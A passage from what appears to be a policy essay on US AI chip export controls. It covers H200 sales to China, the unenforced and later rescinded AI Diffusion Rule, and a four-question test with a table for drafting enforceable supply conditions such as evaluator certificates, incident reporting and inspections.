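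Buyers have had some reason to draw that conclusion. The Bureau added 143 companies and other organisations to its Entity List in 2025 but none in the first half of 2026 (Miller & Chevalier, 2026). The rule that extended the list to affiliates lasted six weeks before the Bureau suspended it as part of a trade deal with China (Husch Blackwell, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*, 2025). Senator Cantwell has asked why the Commerce Department did not act after a classified warning about Megaspeed in May 2026 (UA.News, *US tightens controls on AI technology exports*, 2026).

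Supporters of the H200 sales reply that the government controls who gets the chips. According to FDD (2026), Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that the Bureau had put buyers through a national-security screening and refused some purchase orders, but he did not describe the screening. He also said that only a "very small quantity" of chips had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

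Refusing an order is a safeguard, but it doesn't resolve the criticism about what approved buyers do with the chips. Beijing's reluctance also helps explain the small quantity. The screening may have weakened since. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported in November, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

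The administration's main argument for selling American chips, made by David Sacks, who led its AI policy, is that the sales discourage Huawei from redoubling its efforts to catch up. Matt Pottinger, who advised Trump on Asia in his first term, called this a "fantasy". If Sacks is right, the sales could be worthwhile even if buyers broke every promise, but then the government shouldn't present the promises as protection.

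### The AI Diffusion Rule

A checkable condition also becomes merely symbolic if the supplier declines to enforce it. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule kept advanced chips barred from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, exempted 18 allies from its limits, and capped exports to about 120 other countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. The standard cap per country was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, although approved data-centre operators could import more. The rule also set security requirements for storing the chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

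The Bureau could have enforced the country caps by adding up the TPP in exporters' shipments and refusing licences above the limit. It gave companies 120 days to comply with most of the rule and a year for some of the data-centre requirements (Bureau of Industry and Security). On 13 May 2025, two days before the first deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

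Nvidia and AMD had argued that the caps could push countries towards Chinese suppliers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The European Commission welcomed the change because the rule would have put many EU members in a lower tier than the exempt allies. Both objected to the policy itself, and the Commerce Department did not claim it couldn't count the chips.

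The rule stayed on the books for another 18 months. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that the announcement was a rule that the Department had to submit to Congress (GAO, *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act*, 2026). The Department had also drafted a replacement that would have required some buyers to admit American inspectors, but it withdrew the draft in March 2026 without explanation, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. The draft would also have required buyers of the largest systems to invest in American data centres, so its withdrawal doesn't show that inspections were the problem.

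The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026 and noted that nobody had ever enforced it. A foreign data centre that had spent money to meet the rule's security requirements would have received no approved status in return. Buyers are more likely to invest in meeting a safety condition if they expect it to survive an election. An act of Congress would be harder to abandon than a regulation, and a condition that allies had agreed to would have fewer opponents.

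### A test for the drafter

Someone drafting a supply condition can test it with four questions:

1. What evidence would show a breach?
2. Who would hold that evidence?
3. How soon would it reach the supplier?
4. What would the supplier then withdraw?

"The buyer will develop AI responsibly" fails at the first question. If the developer skipped an evaluation, it could say that it had responsibly judged the model to be harmless. No document or witness could prove it wrong, so the other three questions have no answer. The drafter has to decide which conduct the word is supposed to cover, then write a condition for each part. For a buyer that receives chips every month, the result might look like this:

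| Condition | Evidence of a breach | Who holds it | How soon it arrives | What the supplier withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer has a certificate from an accredited evaluator, issued in the past six months | No valid certificate | The evaluator | Before each shipment | That shipment |
| The evaluator tests every model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP before anyone else uses it | A large training job in the buyer's register with no matching test | The evaluator | At a monthly check | The certificate, and with it all deliveries |
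| The buyer reports serious incidents to the evaluator within three days | A log entry, an employee's account or a victim's complaint | The buyer, its staff and the victims | Within days if a victim complains, otherwise at the monthly check or later | The next delivery |
| The buyer keeps job and incident records for five years and produces any of them within a week | A missing record | The evaluator | Eight days after the request | All deliveries until the record arrives |
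| The buyer admits inspectors at a day's notice | A refusal | The inspectors | The same day | All deliveries until the inspection |

The condition on incidents is the weakest of the five, because a buyer can keep an incident out of its log and hope that its staff stay quiet. The check on models depends on an honestly kept register, so inspectors would need to compare the register with the chips' activity.

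The answers to the fourth question assume that the buyer wants more chips. If it doesn't, the drafter has to tie the condition to something else the buyer needs, such as maintenance or a weekly licence that the chips need to run. The wording should also leave the supplier as little discretion as possible. "Deliveries stop when the certificate lapses" takes effect without a decision, but if the clause says "the supplier may suspend deliveries", the buyer can lobby for an exception.

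The drafter could borrow the presumption in the November rule on remote access and treat a training job as above the limit if the buyer can't produce the job's records.

The supplier could also have the buyer sign a statement of fact before each delivery, such as "every model we trained above 10²⁵ FLOP is on the attached list". If someone later discovered an unlisted model, that would show the statement was false when the buyer signed it, and the supplier could use the buyer's own records to show that the buyer knew.
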